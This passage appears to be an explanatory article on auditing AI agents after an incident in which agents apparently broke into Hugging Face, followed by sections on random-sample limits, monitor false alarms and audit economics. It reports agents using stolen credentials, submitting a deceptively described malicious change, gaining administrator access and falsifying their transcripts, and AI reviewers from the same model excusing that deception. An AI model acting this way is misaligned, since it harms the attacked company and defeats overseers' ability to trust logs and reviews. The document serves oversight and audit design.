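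The larger dataset changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of one two-day visit, METR could have written an honest, careful report that missed this.

The test compared the transcripts with only one message board, so it could not count agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the system that hosted it, and METR found the estimate plausible without examining it closely. OpenAI also held both the transcripts and the record of the board. The agents had gained administrator access to the host system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board, so they may have been able to delete messages. METR found no sign of a successful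 deletion and thought one unlikely, but could not rule it out.

### AI reviewers that adopted the agents' view

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many contained millions of words or word fragments. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search the data, classify behaviour and write summaries. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

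The reviewers made some ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. More troublingly, the reviewers often adopted the view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

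An investigator who relied on those summaries would have treated permission from fellow intruders as a reason for leniency. The bias runs in one direction, so reading more summaries would not average it out. The investigators noticed it only by reading the original passages, and they warn that their overall impression may still be too charitable to the agents.

The reviewers were also connected to the events, because the same model had supplied about 5% of the agents involved. METR didn't notice any reviewer lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have. Using a different company's model would have removed this connection, although OpenAI might not have agreed to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

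Auditors can give an AI reviewer transcripts with known violations and measure how often it misses them. The investigators ran a rough version of this test by accident. An early search for deception missed all the falsified transcripts. A later search specifically for them found 96 but missed several that the investigators already knew about, so they treated 96 as a minimum.

### Records from the company that was attacked

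Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion and published its own timeline, so an auditor can check part of OpenAI's account against a source OpenAI did not write. OpenAI stated that it ended the investigation period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders' access that day, and the transcripts that METR analysed also show the agents losing access then.

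The server logs and the agents' transcripts cover different parts of the event. A server's logs can show which requests arrived, which accounts made them and which files left the server, but not that an agent hoped to find the scorer's code. The transcripts contain that reasoning, though an agent may believe that a command succeeded when it failed. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not observed the agents successfully creating accounts at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account database would be a better place to check this than the agents' own reports of their progress.

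The logs of Hugging Face, the attacked company, may also be unreliable because the agents ran their own code on its servers. An investigator would need to establish which logs the agents could have reached. Copies that Hugging Face had already sent to a separate system would be more reliable than files left on the affected machines.

METR's scope did not include the extent of the damage, so its report can't confirm Hugging Face's account of what the intruders obtained. A full investigation would combine both companies' records and look for the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for such work, including checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

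### What a clean random sample shows

When auditors can't read everything, a random sample lets them calculate how much they may have missed. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of an agent's logged actions at random, checks each one correctly and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the sample:

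(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

An auditor who finds no violations in a random sample of about 300 logged actions can state, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of all the logged actions were violations. This limit is approximately three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would require a sample of about 3,000 with no violations.

An upper limit of 1% on the violation rate still allows about 100 violations among 10,000 actions. If only one action broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of missing it. A sample with no violations therefore can't show that the agent never broke the rule, though it may be enough for someone who can tolerate a small number of violations.

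The calculation covers only actions in the log. If the log omits 5% of the agent's actions, all of those could be violations, and the upper limit on the violation rate for all actions rises from about 1% to about 6%. A larger sample can't bring the limit below 5%, because it would come from the same incomplete log. An auditor who suspects gaps would do better to trace events from an independent record, as METR did with the message board.

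The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If an AI reviewer catches only 70% of them, 300 clean results provide about as much evidence as 210 from a reviewer that catches every violation, and the limit rises to 1.4%. If the reviewer consistently excuses one kind of violation, the sample provides no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Violations often occur together, which affects how the auditor should draw the sample. Suppose 100 agents each take 100 actions, and five of the agents break the rules in everything they do, so 5% of all actions are violations. An auditor who picks 300 actions at random from the whole log is almost certain to find a violation, but one who reads all 300 actions of three randomly chosen agents has an 86% chance of finding none. Reading an agent's whole transcript makes its actions easier to understand, so auditors may have to accept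 that three transcripts are closer to three observations than to 300.

If the firm learns which entries the auditor will check before it hands over the log, it can correct those entries first. The auditor should therefore obtain a checkpoint of the complete log, then draw the random numbers, and then ask for the entries.

### When more audits lead to more concealment

Audits also change the behaviour of the people being audited. More frequent audits make violations riskier but give people more reason to hide them.

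Suppose 100 firms could each save money by skipping a required approval, and their savings are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. If an auditor catches a firm, the firm pays $40,000. A firm can spend $3,000 to hide the violation, which reduces the chance that an audit finds it from 100% to 25%. Each firm knows how likely an audit is and picks the option with the best expected return.

If the chance of an audit is 5%, the expected penalty for an open violation is $2,000, and hiding it would cost more. The 80 firms that save more than $2,000 therefore break the rule openly. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty for an open violation is $8,000, but hiding it costs $5,000, made up of $3,000 for the hiding and an expected penalty of $2,000. The 50 firms that save more than $5,000 therefore break the rule and hide it.

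| Chance of an audit | Firms that comply | Firms that violate openly | Firms that violate and hide it | Share of audits that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 80 | 0 | 20 | 5% |

Raising the chance of an audit from 5% to 20% prevents 30 violations, but the number of firms hiding violations rises from none to 50. Someone who judged the policy by the audit results would also greatly overestimate its success, because the share of audits that find a violation falls by 84% while the true number of violations falls by only 38%.

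More audits do not always lead to more concealment. In the last row, audits are frequent enough that hiding violations is no longer profitable for most firms. The result also depends on firms knowing the chance of an audit, caring only about money and having an effective way to hide violations. A firm that breaks the rule by mistake has no reason to respond this way.

Independent records can make concealment less effective. If they let auditors find 90% of hidden violations instead of 25%, hiding no longer pays at a 20% chance of an audit. Only the 20 firms that save more than $8,000 by breaking the rule then do so, and they do it openly. The original auditors achieved the same level of compliance with two and a half times as many audits.

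*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that when regulators try to audit more often by using AI to monitor firms continuously, partial investment can cause congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review every alert, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection.

For example, a firm's agents might take 10,000 actions a week, including 20 violations, while the regulator's staff can review 60 alerts. A monitor that catches 18 of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions produces about 118 alerts. If the staff choose 60 of these at random, they will confirm about nine violations. A more sensitive monitor that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 3% of the other actions produces about 319 alerts, and the same staff will confirm about four. Jin and colleagues add that firms can also use AI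 to redesign their conduct more cheaply in response to enforcement, and that the regulator then needs more monitoring to deter them.
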